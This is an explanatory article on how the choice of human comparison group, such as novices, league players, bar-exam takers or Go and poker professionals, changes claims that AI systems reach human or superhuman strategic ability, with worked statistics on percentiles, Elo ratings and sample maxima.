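# How the choice of human comparison group shapes claims about AI strategic ability

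## Who "the human" is in a comparison with AI

Researchers and companies often describe what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by comparing it with people. They report that a program plays a game at human level, forecasts elections as well as experts do, or writes code that beats most human entries in a contest. Each report depends on a *comparison pool*, the people the researchers measured the system against. They use a score, rank or time from this pool as the reference point for human performance, called the *human baseline*. Pools range from members of the public who have never seen the task to world champions, so "human-level" can mean quite different things in two honest reports.

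*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, an AI agent that Meta built for Diplomacy, a board game whose seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. The paper reports that Cicero "ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game". The participants were players in one online league on webDiplomacy.net, which used a fast form of the game with five-minute negotiations. Cicero played them between August and October 2022. The comparison therefore excludes people who don't play Diplomacy, people who play it only in person, and people who play only the slower forms, where negotiation is more detailed. It also excludes anyone who played only one game in the league. The top 10% figure is a rank, so it doesn't show how far Cicero was ahead of the players ranked below it.

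Excluding people who played only one game could have either raised or lowered Cicero's rank. Those who leave after a single game may well be weaker than those who stay, and without them the pool is harder to beat. But Diplomacy results vary a lot from game to game, and someone who played once and won would rank near the top on that one score, so excluding such people could also help Cicero's rank. The authors state the exclusion openly, and it is sensible, but shortening the result to "top 10% of humans" introduces a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the people in the sample differ systematically from the people the claim is about.

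### Strategic capability and how researchers test it

Diplomacy tests *strategic capability*, which is skill at choosing actions toward a goal when the outcome depends on other agents, uncertain events or long chains of steps. Some definitions are narrower. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats foresight as the distinguishing feature, meaning the ability to anticipate what other players will do and how that affects one's own choice. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) adds adaptation and long-horizon planning against an adversary. The wider definition also covers forecasting, which may not involve an adversary.

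Games are popular tests because they supply opponents and agreed scoring, and because different games test different skills. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, gives this as the reason Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle added two games to a platform that began with chess. Chess shows both players the whole board and rewards planning. Poker players can't see each other's cards, so they must estimate probabilities, and in Werewolf a group must find the liars among its members by talking. Forecasting tests only how well a person or a model handles uncertainty. Each gives a probability for an event, and both are judged by whether it happens.

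Much of programming consists of well-specified tasks with a right answer, but *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a contest between two language models. In every round, each model edits its own codebase, and the resulting programs then compete in an arena such as simulated tank combat or poker. Between rounds, each model can read the logs of earlier matches but cannot see its opponent's code. Over 15 rounds, it has to work out why it lost, decide what to change and predict what its opponent will change.

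A good result on such a test does not show how the player achieved it. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) sorts 84 groups of recent chess studies by nine stages of reasoning, from keeping track of the board to judging one's own confidence. It treats planning and choosing a move as separate stages, and does not count strong moves alone as evidence of planning. Human baselines mostly measure results. A system that matches a grandmaster's results may not plan as the grandmaster does, and may then fail in positions where the grandmaster would not.

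### How people enter a pool

Novices are people doing the task for the first time. For *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Other researchers recruit testers through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. University laboratories can easily recruit students, and such samples can be tiny. *VISTA* (2026), which compares one AI system with people on several benchmarks, takes its human reference for the benchmark GameWorld from a study with two players, both graduate students in computer science. It uses one person, the less experienced of the two, to represent first-time human play.

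Anonymous online players are self-selected. They were already playing on the server because they like the game, and researchers usually know little about them beyond their record. Repeat players enter a comparison pool by taking part more than once in the contest or league that a ranking is based on.

A professional either earns money with the skill or holds a recognised competitive rank in it, so a study has to say which it means. Champions, who qualify by winning, were the usual opponents in the famous matches. AlphaGo played Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, and Libratus beat champion poker players in 2017. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls such game-playing systems superhuman but adds "as measured against top professionals", a qualification people often omit when they repeat the claim. Today's strongest chess engines are far better than the machine that beat Garry Kasparov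 in 1997.

Some comparison groups consist of programs people wrote earlier, not people playing live. Yang and colleagues also collected human-written programs for two programming games, 58 for one and 264 for the other, and ranked them from weakest to strongest. A language model then worked its way up the ranking, revising its own code between rounds while the human programs stayed unchanged. Other tests leave people out entirely. Since Cicero, general-purpose language models have become able to play full Diplomacy without special training, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) scores each of them as France against a fixed set of other models. The leaderboards that Kelly describes also rank models only against each other, so first place doesn't show whether a model is better or worse than people.

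### The people, the statistic and the conditions

Producing a human baseline means deciding whom to sample, which statistic will represent the sample, and under what conditions the people will perform. Reports tend to use the word "human" without distinguishing these decisions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is unusually useful for separating them because it tested five human pools on the same task. A persuader chatted by text with a stranger about a British policy question, and the stranger rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The last column gives the shift in agreement minus the shift in a control group that chatted about a neutral topic.

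| Pool | How people entered | Preparation | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Sample of Prolific workers, representative of the UK | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Recruits from a UK fundraising firm | Issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | Top tenth or so of a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | At least semifinalists in a major international competition | 21 days' notice, about 8 paid hours of research, 1.5 hours of live practice | 8.3 |
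| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, returning | About 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |

The AI systems beat every pool, but their lead narrowed from 8.2 points over random laypeople to 4.6 over elite debaters. A slightly different calculation puts the coached debaters 6.0 points behind before coaching and 4.1 after.

The canvassers had a median of about 10,000 career conversations, yet they did no better than amateurs selected through a tournament. Their skill may depend on meeting people in person and not carry over to typing. Whatever the reason, professionals are not necessarily better at the task the researchers set. The groups in the table also worked under different conditions. Debaters had more notice and practice than random laypeople and far more money at stake, so the difference between 4.7 and 8.3 combines the effects of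 talent and preparation. This suited the researchers' aim of giving the humans their best chance, but the table doesn't show how well an unprepared debater would have done.

The conditions set for the AI matter as much. The AI answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Which comparison is fair depends on its purpose. The unrestricted one is right for a campaign that pays for persuasion by the conversation, since it will not slow its chatbot down. The restricted one is better for testing whether the AI argues more persuasively, message for message.

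Hackenburg and colleagues mostly compare averages, but they also estimated an effect for each persuader. The best human reached 9.9 points against 13.9 for the AI, so comparing the AI with the average person or the best one leads to the same verdict. In *CodeClash*, the two comparisons lead to different verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model in the main tournament, won no rounds against a bot written by one expert, and the abstract accordingly reports that models lose every round to expert programmers. Yet on the ranked lists of human programs, GPT-5 mini got past number 57 of 58 in one game and number 260 of 264 in the other, in the best of five attempts. These two results give very different impressions of where the models stood. Both are about models from 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken.

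The choice of statistic can also change what a figure like 100% means. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the *ARC-AGI-3* games. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it, so the 100% describes what someone in a group of ten can do, and a typical tester may well fail some of the games. To score an AI on a level, the foundation ranks only the people who finished that level by how few actions they needed and takes the upper median, for instance the third of four or five. If that person needed *h* actions and the AI needed *a*, the AI's score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap, so 10 human actions against 100 by the AI give 1%. The foundation also tracks a "best first-run" figure, which combines the fewest actions anyone needed on each level and so doesn't describe any one person's play. Using that figure as *h* would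 lower the AI's score.

A full score means that, over each game as a whole, the AI system was about as efficient as a mid-ranking player among the first-timers who finished. It does not show that the system was more efficient than the best of them.

Forecasting researchers often use another statistic, the combined forecast of a group. Individual errors partly cancel when forecasts are combined, so the combined forecast tends to be more accurate than most members' own forecasts. An AI system can therefore be more accurate than the typical member but less accurate than the combined forecast.

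Time limits, tools, practice and pay rarely get the same attention. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, want people to work with the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to describe the conditions of the human test and any important differences from the AI's. Published human baselines fall short of these recommendations, at least in tests of image understanding. *HumanVQA* (2026) counts 49 human baselines among 101 benchmark reports, and only one of the 49 comes with a time limit. Pay can also have unintended effects. Some *ARC-AGI-3* testers, who were offered $5 for each game they solved, skipped quickly through the hard games to find easy ones, and the foundation discarded their sessions.

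The comparison also depends on what people know about their opponent. Meta did not tell Cicero's opponents that a particular game included a machine. In earlier experiments without dialogue, several players had said they tried to identify the AI so they could attack it. Secrecy made the comparison with human players cleaner, but it also means Cicero earned its rank against opponents who were not looking for a machine.

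### What a comparison can support

The most modest claim is that a system does better than a typical person. Burnell and colleagues propose testing this claim by comparing the system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and reporting what share of them it outperforms. This sample leaves out everyone with less schooling, so who counts as typical is partly a matter of definition. Testing a claim that a system beats the typical practitioner requires a comparison with people who regularly do the task, such as the canvassers.

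"Better than the best" is much harder to define because a sample's maximum depends on its size. The best of ten people is usually weaker than the best of ten thousand. Burnell and colleagues therefore use the 99th percentile as their upper mark and note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* and argue that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well documented enough to measure the differences that claims of "super-human" performance rely on.

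A still stronger claim is that no human could exploit the system. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, let *u*(*s*, *t*) be the average payoff of the AI's strategy *s* against an opponent's strategy *t*, with zero for breaking even. Games against a pool of *n* people estimate the mean of *u*(*s*, *t*ᵢ), where *t*ᵢ is the strategy of person *i*. A claim to beat the best of them is about the smallest of the *n* values. To be unexploitable, the system needs *u*(*s*, *t*) ≥ 0 for every possible *t*, including strategies that nobody in the pool has thought of. Beating any number of champions therefore cannot prove the claim, because someone else may still find a winning method, which would refute it.

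The claim that no human could beat a program has to rest on theory. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that certain algorithms that learn by playing against themselves will approach an unbeatable strategy in any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and a large enough model. A real program stops training before it reaches that limit, so the theorem does not prove that the program is unbeatable. The guarantee also fails in games where players can cooperate. An agent that reached superhuman strength in two-player versions of Diplomacy through self-play did poorly in games with several humans, because it had never learned what human allies expect.

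The right comparison group depends on the decision it will inform. An employer deciding whether AI could replace workers needs a baseline from people who do that job, with their usual tools and pay. Hackenburg and colleagues came fairly close to this. They had canvassers and an AI ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased giving by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6%, but these were text chats with survey participants rather than canvassing in the field.

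The useful comparison for judging whether AI helps novices is between novices who have the AI and similar novices who do not. Neither the system's own score nor a champion's result measures that benefit. Ciancarini and Pareschi caution that people who improve with an AI's help may still do worse than the AI would alone.

Someone worried about AI defeating experts needs to test it against the strongest opponents available, who should have time to prepare and preferably a chance to study the AI. Even then, the test may leave out the most relevant experts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested world champion debaters but warn that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

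## How the pool changes the number

A system's measured standing can change a great deal while its skill stays the same. The simplest case is the *percentile rank*, the share of a comparison pool that scored below a given performance. If the pool's scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), a system with score *a* has the percentile rank

*P* = Φ((*a* − μ)/σ)

Here μ is the pool's mean score and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Roughly two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the mean. The function Φ converts the result into a share of the pool, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

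The pool affects both μ and σ in this formula. A stronger pool raises μ, which lowers the system's rank. A pool of people with similar ability has a small σ, so a modest lead or deficit changes the rank by many places. In the invented example below, repeat players are stronger and closer in ability than the general pool, and professionals are stronger and closer still.

| Pool | μ | σ | Percentile if the system scores 1 | Percentile if it scores 2 |
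|---|---|---|---|---|
| General pool | 0 | 1 | 84th | 98th |
| Repeat players | 0.8 | 0.7 | 61st | 96th |
| Professionals | 2 | 0.4 | Below the 1st | 50th |

A system that scores 1 is one point below the average professional, but professionals' scores vary so little that this gap is 2.5 standard deviations, and the system beats almost none of them. The pool also affects how fast progress seems. Raising the score from 1 to 2 adds about 14 percentile points against the general pool and 49 against professionals.

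Converting a percentile from one pool to another requires knowing where both pools stand on a common scale. With these invented figures, a system at the edge of the top 10% of repeat players scores about 1.7, which beats 96% of the general pool and 22% of professionals. Published percentiles rarely come with the figures needed to convert them. Someone who knows only that Cicero ranked in the top 10% of its league's repeat players can't work out how it would have done against the world's best Diplomacy players.

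### Ratings

Chess players and many programs have a *rating*, a number estimated from wins and losses. The most familiar method is the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. It predicts a player's expected score in a game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. In the standard version, which appears in the Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae*, the expected score is

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

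where *D* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal players each expect 0.5, and a lead of 200 points raises the expectation to 0.76. After an event, the player's rating changes by *K*(*A* − *E*), with *A* the actual score, *E* now the total expected over all the games, and *K* a constant that sets how fast ratings move. With *K* = 20, beating an equal opponent once earns 10 points.

The predicted score depends only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change it. Game results determine the gaps between players, but the level of the whole scale is a convention. FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, calls its scale "an arbitrary one" in its rating regulations. It calculates a newcomer's first rating as if they had also drawn two games against opponents rated 1800. The free chess website Lichess starts everyone at 1500,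 and its median rating stays close to that number regardless of who plays there. Lichess warns in *Chess rating systems* that ratings "only serve to compare the skill of players within the same rating pool". The same caution applies to the ratings of competitive programmers on the website Codeforces.

The rating of a Google DeepMind chess program depended heavily on which opponents it accepted. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on positions from 10 million Lichess games. It learned to predict the chance of winning after each legal move, as estimated by Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine. It plays the move with the highest predicted chance, without searching through the replies that might follow. Its blitz (fast chess) rating on Lichess was 2895 over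 174 games when it accepted only human challengers, and 2299 over 228 games when it also accepted other programs, which made up more than 95% of its opponents.

The gap is 596 points. If the two numbers belonged to two players in one pool, the Elo formula would expect the higher-rated player to take about 97% of the points. (Lichess uses a refinement of Elo called Glicko-2, so such percentages are approximate for its ratings.)

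Mixing the two pools can also make unequal players look nearly equal. Stockfish, with 1.5 seconds per position, reached 2940 against Lichess bots, only 45 points above the transformer's rating against humans. If both ratings were on one scale, Stockfish would be expected to take 56% of the points in games between them. But Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among programs, with 400 games for each pair, and Stockfish finished 636 rating points ahead of the transformer, which implies about 97%. The transformer's tournament rating of 2299 matches its Lichess rating against bots because the researchers used that rating to set the tournament's scale.

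The researchers offer three possible causes for the gap between 2895 and 2299. The first is that humans tend to resign hopeless positions while bots play on, and the transformer was bad at finishing games it had already won. Its training data valued every forced checkmate at 100%, so it could switch between winning plans until it made a mistake. The researchers had partly fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the transformer's top five all looked more than 99% certain to win. The second is that few humans on Lichess play bots, so few games connect the two pools' rating scales. The third is that bots may punish the transformer's occasional tactical errors more severely than humans do, a suggestion based on a chess master's informal look at some games.

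If the gap arises only because the two rating scales are misaligned, the transformer plays equally well in both settings and only its ratings differ. If resignations or unpunished errors explain the gap, the transformer performs better against humans than against programs of similar strength, and no single rating can describe its play. Ruoss and colleagues did not test which explanation is right, and they restrict their claim of grandmaster-level play to human opponents.

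Even that claim depends on which humans played. Arjun, a writer on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Lichess's ordinary matchmaking does not pair people with bots, so the opponents had sought out a bot to challenge. In *The Google Searchless chess engine* (2024), the grandmaster Matthew Sadler looked at the seven games in the paper and felt that the human opposition "was not that strong". He guessed that 2895 on Lichess might equal about 2500 in over-the-board chess, which is the rating a grandmaster needs.

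A rating estimated from a long run of wins against weak players is also imprecise. Under the Elo formula, scoring 98 out of 100 implies a lead of 676 points and scoring 99 implies 798, so the result of a single game can change the estimate by more than 120 points.

One of the paper's authors answered Arjun on the forum with unpublished results. The program had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 at blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games, and many opponents with ratings around 1500 were much stronger players using second accounts. Arjun accepted this and revised the post. The 6–0 result is probably better evidence than the rating because the opponent's identity and strength are known, though six blitz games against one person is a small sample.

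Newer chess networks have since overtaken this one, but the evidence from human opponents is not always stronger. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero. In the paper's own test against a person, the network won 5–0 against one player rated above 2100. A 2400 player would be expected to score 85% against a 2100 player, so five straight wins can't distinguish a grandmaster from a somewhat weaker master. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that its much weaker program had a blitz rating of 1493, better than 51% of Lichess players. Only about seven of the 55 games behind that rating (13%) were against humans. If playing Lichess bots lowered this program's rating as much as it lowered DeepMind's, the 51% figure is too low.

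Chess engines also have their own rating lists. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes a rating of 3652 for Stockfish from one such list, in the same sentence as the DeepMind program's rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess. The difference between the two ratings has no clear meaning because they come from different pools.

### The best of a group and its median

Comparing a system with the best person in a pool makes the size of the pool part of the result. For *n* people drawn at random from a normal distribution, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give this approximation for how many standard deviations the best one stands above the mean, on average:

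(0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

The expected best score is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 people, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The approximation is close to the exact value for 10 people, which is 1.539 in a University of Washington table. Recruiting 100 people instead of 10 therefore raises the "best human" by almost one standard deviation, even though both groups come from the same population.

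A system two standard deviations above the mean outperforms about 98% of people. Its chance of beating everyone in a random group of *n* is Φ(2)ⁿ, or 79% for a group of ten, 10% for a hundred and almost zero for a thousand. The top human score also varies more among small groups. Its standard deviation, by a second formula from Balakrishnan and colleagues, is about 0.59 for groups of ten and 0.35 for groups of a thousand. Two laboratories that each test ten people could therefore easily report quite different top human scores.

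The winner of a contest may not be the most skilled entrant, because luck also affects scores. If skill and luck contribute equally to the variation in scores, the winner among 1,000 entrants would score about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, but would average only 1.6 on a second attempt. A baseline from a single contest therefore reflects both skill and luck.

Taking the best of several attempts by an AI system raises its score, just as a larger pool raises the best human score. The best of five independent attempts averages 1.16 standard deviations above a typical attempt, where the standard deviation is that of the system's own attempts. *CodeClash* counts a model's best of five attempts when ranking it against human programs, which may raise the model's rank.

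Taking the best result separately for each part of a test, as the ARC Prize Foundation's "best first-run" figure does, raises the human benchmark further. If ten people's results on nine levels differed only by luck, the best result on each level would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, but the best individual's average over the nine levels would be only about 0.5 above it.

A team's combined forecast is often the median of its members' forecasts. In this invented example, three forecasters give probabilities for three events, all of which then happen. The error on each event is the squared difference between the forecast and 1.

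| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 60% | 20% | 0.27 |
| Forecaster B | 60% | 20% | 90% | 0.27 |
| Forecaster C | 20% | 90% | 60% | 0.27 |
| Team median | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.16 |

The median is not the best forecast on any event, yet it beats all three people overall. The truth on a yes-or-no question is at one end of the probability scale, so at least half the team is always at least as far from it as the median is. Different members tend to beat the median on different questions, so few stay ahead of it for long.

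A team gains more when its members make different mistakes. If 25 people have independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, the median's typical error is about a quarter of one member's. If half the variance of each person's error comes from a mistake they all share, the median's typical error can't fall below 71% of one member's, however many people join. A single expert on a team of novices may also be more accurate than the median. In the example, a forecaster with an average error of 0.20 would be less accurate than the median but more accurate than every member of the team.

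### Ranks in a group of twenty

In a group of about twenty, a little luck can change ranks a lot. In the University of Washington table of typical scores at each rank, the winner among twenty people is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean and the runner-up is 1.41 above it. Neighbours in the middle of the group are only about 0.12 standard deviations apart.

Suppose an AI system joins the twenty people. Its typical score is about 0.75, which would tie it with the fifth-placed person, and its luck on the day has a standard deviation of 0.5. One standard deviation of good luck would put it third, and the same amount of bad luck would put it ninth. About a third of the time, its luck would be more extreme than that in one direction or the other. This calculation holds the twenty people at their typical scores, and the range would be wider if their luck varied too. Luck can shift rankings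 this way in forecasting tournaments such as the Metaculus Cup as much as in games.

Using the twenty people to represent a larger population adds uncertainty. A system that beats 18 of the 20 is in the top 10% of that group. If the group is a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the population the system would beat runs from 68% to 99%. If the system beats all 20, the lower end is still only 83%.

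### Who gets left out

The Cicero ranking excluded people who played only once. Excluding them can raise or lower a system's rank, and the direction can depend on how good the system is.

An invented league ranks people by their average score. Half are regulars, who play 16 games each, and half are newcomers, who play once. Regulars' skill has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Newcomers are weaker on average, with a mean of −0.5 and the same standard deviation. Luck has a standard deviation of 2 in a single game and 0.5 in an average over 16 games. With skill and luck combined, the standard deviation is about 1.1 for regulars' averages and about 2.2 for newcomers' single scores.

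A program that averages 1.5 beats 91% of the regulars but only 81% of the newcomers, because some of the newcomers had one very good game. Excluding newcomers raises it from the 86th percentile to the 91st. A program that averages 0 beats 50% of the regulars and 59% of the newcomers, so excluding newcomers lowers it from the 54th percentile to the 50th. At an average of 0.5, excluding them makes no difference. Removing weaker people can therefore raise a strong program's percentile, but the size and direction of the effect in a real league depend on data that the percentile alone does not include.

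A dispute over GPT-4's bar exam score shows the effect of a pool in which people retaking the exam are the weaker group. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. It scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. The VnExpress news report *Stellar or so-so?* traces the 90th-percentile figure to a comparison with people who took the Illinois bar exam in February 2019.

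Many people who fail the bar exam in July retake it in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, kept GPT-4's scores as reported and compared them with other pools of candidates. He estimated its percentile rank as follows:

| Pool | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
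|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

July candidates also include repeaters, about 23% nationally, who average 16 points less than first-timers on the 200-point multiple-choice half. To exclude them, Martínez used the percentile formula with the first-timers' mean of 287.6 and a standard deviation of about 35 points, which he inferred from New York pass rates. This puts GPT-4's score 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, at the 62nd percentile of first-timers.

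About 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 also outscores another 31% of first-timers, who make up 45% of the 69% who passed. The abstract of Martínez's paper gives 48%, but that matches a score of 300 in his table, so 45% is the better figure for GPT-4's 298.

According to VnExpress, the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject Martínez's conclusion. His estimates rest on assumptions, including that scores are normally distributed, but the drop from February to July doesn't depend on that one because it comes directly from the Illinois percentile charts. Martínez also questioned how the original researchers graded the essays. Grading affects the score, so this objection would matter in any pool.

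The right row of the table depends on the claim. Martínez suggested in the New York State Bar Association article *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that first-time candidates are the fairest general comparison, and that those who passed are the fairest for a claim about lawyers. Those who passed are still an imperfect stand-in for practising lawyers, and people who need only a score of 270 to get a licence have little reason to aim for 300.

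People who return to a games league often do so because they enjoy the game and are good at it, while most people who retake a bar exam have failed it. Applying Cicero's filter to the bar exam would keep only the repeaters and make GPT-4 look even better. GPT-4's score of 298 in the original announcement is 28 points above the usual pass mark, regardless of who else sat the exam.

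## Staged matches with professionals, and what repeated attempts reveal

The best-known tests of game-playing programs involved very few people, compared with the thousands who sit a bar exam. A laboratory invites one or more professionals to a short match and, if the program wins, reports that it has beaten a professional. That opponent may be a regional champion, the best player in the world, or an expert in a slightly different skill. The match format also limits how much the opponent can learn about the program before the match ends.

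### Go

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 board, and the player who controls more of it wins. Professionals hold ranks from 1 to 9 dan. In October 2015 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a private match against Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional. AlphaGo won 5–0, but Fan won two of five informal games at a faster pace. The strongest players at the time were in East Asia.

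DeepMind announced the result of AlphaGo's October games in January 2016. Professionals who studied the games found mistakes in AlphaGo's play, and Lee Sedol, a 9-dan player with 18 international titles, expected to win easily. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in Seoul that March. The professionals may have judged the October games correctly, but DeepMind had since spent five months improving the program.

Lee won only the fourth game. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), credits his 78th move, which AlphaGo had not predicted. The program then made several elementary mistakes and resigned. Ke Jie, a Chinese player who held four world titles at 19, was confident he could beat it. Around the new year of 2017, an improved AlphaGo played online as Master and won 60 games in a row. It then beat Ke 3–0 in May. According to the newspaper, that match convinced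 the Go world that people could no longer close the gap.

The 3–0 score against Ke is weak evidence by itself. A program that wins 37% of its games will still sweep three about one time in twenty, and one that wins 55% will sweep five about as often. By the same standard, Master's 60 straight wins point to a win rate of at least 95%, though those were fast online games against many different people.

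Programs have improved since, and the latest staged match gave the human a head start. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, won 2–1 against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. He began each game with two stones on the board. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), values this head start at 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning. Shin lost the first game, so the percentage presumably assumes that both sides play like a strong program. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

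Shin said after the first game that KataGo's third move had made all his preparation useless. For the second, he switched to an opening that settles a large area early, according to the newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). This left KataGo less room to catch up, and Shin won by 4.5 points. He again avoided fights in the third game and won by 11.5 points.

PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits Shin's two-stone head start. The result was still impressive, because KataGo had dominated earlier games against professionals with the same head start, and observers had thought that even one win would be a success for Shin. The handicap also made the match a better indication of the size of the gap than another 3–0 defeat would have been. Based on three games, the best human player needs roughly two stones to compete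 with KataGo under these conditions.

### Poker

Two poker programs beat professionals within a few months of each other, but the two groups of opponents had little in common. Both programs played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), where the big blind is the larger of two bets that players must make before seeing their cards. Professionals consider 50 mbb a sizable margin, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750 mbb.

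In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) recruited opponents for their program of the same name through the International Federation of Poker and accepted those who described themselves as professionals. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2018) tested their program Libratus against four specialists in the two-player game: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou.

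| | DeepStack | Libratus |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 33 professionals from 17 countries | 4 specialists |
| Dates | November–December 2016 | January 2017 |
| Format | Online, 3,000 hands each within four weeks | 20 days of play at a casino |
| Hands played | 44,852 | 120,000 |
| Money for the humans | C$5,000, C$2,500 and C$1,250 for the three best finishers | US$200,000 in total, with $20,000 guaranteed to each player |
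| Program's win rate | 486 mbb | 147 mbb |

DeepStack's margin is more than three times as large, but that doesn't show it was the better program. Only 11 of its 33 opponents finished their 3,000 hands, one of them after the deadline. Against those 11, its average win rate was 394 mbb per hand. The results for each player imply that the other 22 lost about 742 mbb per hand, nearly as much as if they had folded every time. Some may have been weak or lost interest. A player who fell far behind had little reason to continue, because only the three best finishers earned anything.

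Even among the players who finished, estimated losses ranged from 70 to 1,009 mbb. The six with the smallest losses lost 154 mbb on average, close to what the specialists lost to Libratus. Picking those six afterwards favours lucky players, so their similar losses aren't evidence of equal skill. The range of results does show how much DeepStack's average depended on which professionals signed up.

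These figures for DeepStack were calculated with a method that removes much of the effect of luck. It estimates how much each deal and each of DeepStack's own random choices helped either side, then subtracts the total. This cuts the standard deviation by about 85%, which let Moravčík and colleagues draw conclusions about individuals from 3,000 hands. The adjustment can even turn a win into a loss. Martin Sturc, who finished first, won 515 mbb per hand in chips, but he lost an estimated 70 after adjustment, with a margin of error of 119. Of the players who finished, he was the only one DeepStack did not beat by a statistically significant margin.

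The specialists had much more at stake. Beyond the guaranteed money, Brown and Sandholm divided $120,000 according to how much better each player did than the worst of the four, so even a player who was losing badly to Libratus could earn more by playing well. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that the program finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips. That is $14.72 per hand, or the 147 mbb shown in the table, with a big blind of $100. Libratus also beat each of the four individually.

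Brown and Sandholm object that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in the two-player game. They add that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs, whereas Libratus had beaten the previous leader by 63 mbb. Moravčík and colleagues published before this objection appeared, so their paper does not answer it directly, but part of their case relies on a test that needs no human opponents.

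The test concerns *exploitability*, the most that any opponent could win on average against a fixed strategy. In a balanced two-player game it is

ε(*s*) = maxₜ [−*u*(*s*, *t*)]

where *u*(*s*, *t*) is again the program's average payoff against strategy *t*. Moravčík and colleagues explain with rock-paper-scissors why match results are a poor guide to it. A player who almost always chooses rock will tie, on average, with one who chooses at random. Yet an opponent who always chooses paper would beat the first player nearly every time and gain nothing against the second. Two earlier poker programs had roughly tied against each other in the same way, although one was much easier to exploit.

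Nobody can calculate the exact exploitability of a strategy for this form of poker, because the game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Moravčík and colleagues instead calculated a lower bound, using a method called local best response. The method uses a program's exact action probabilities to work out which cards the program may hold, then picks the action that would win most if nobody bet again. It won more than 3,000 mbb against each of several leading programs, over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand, but lost at least 350 mbb to DeepStack in every main setting.

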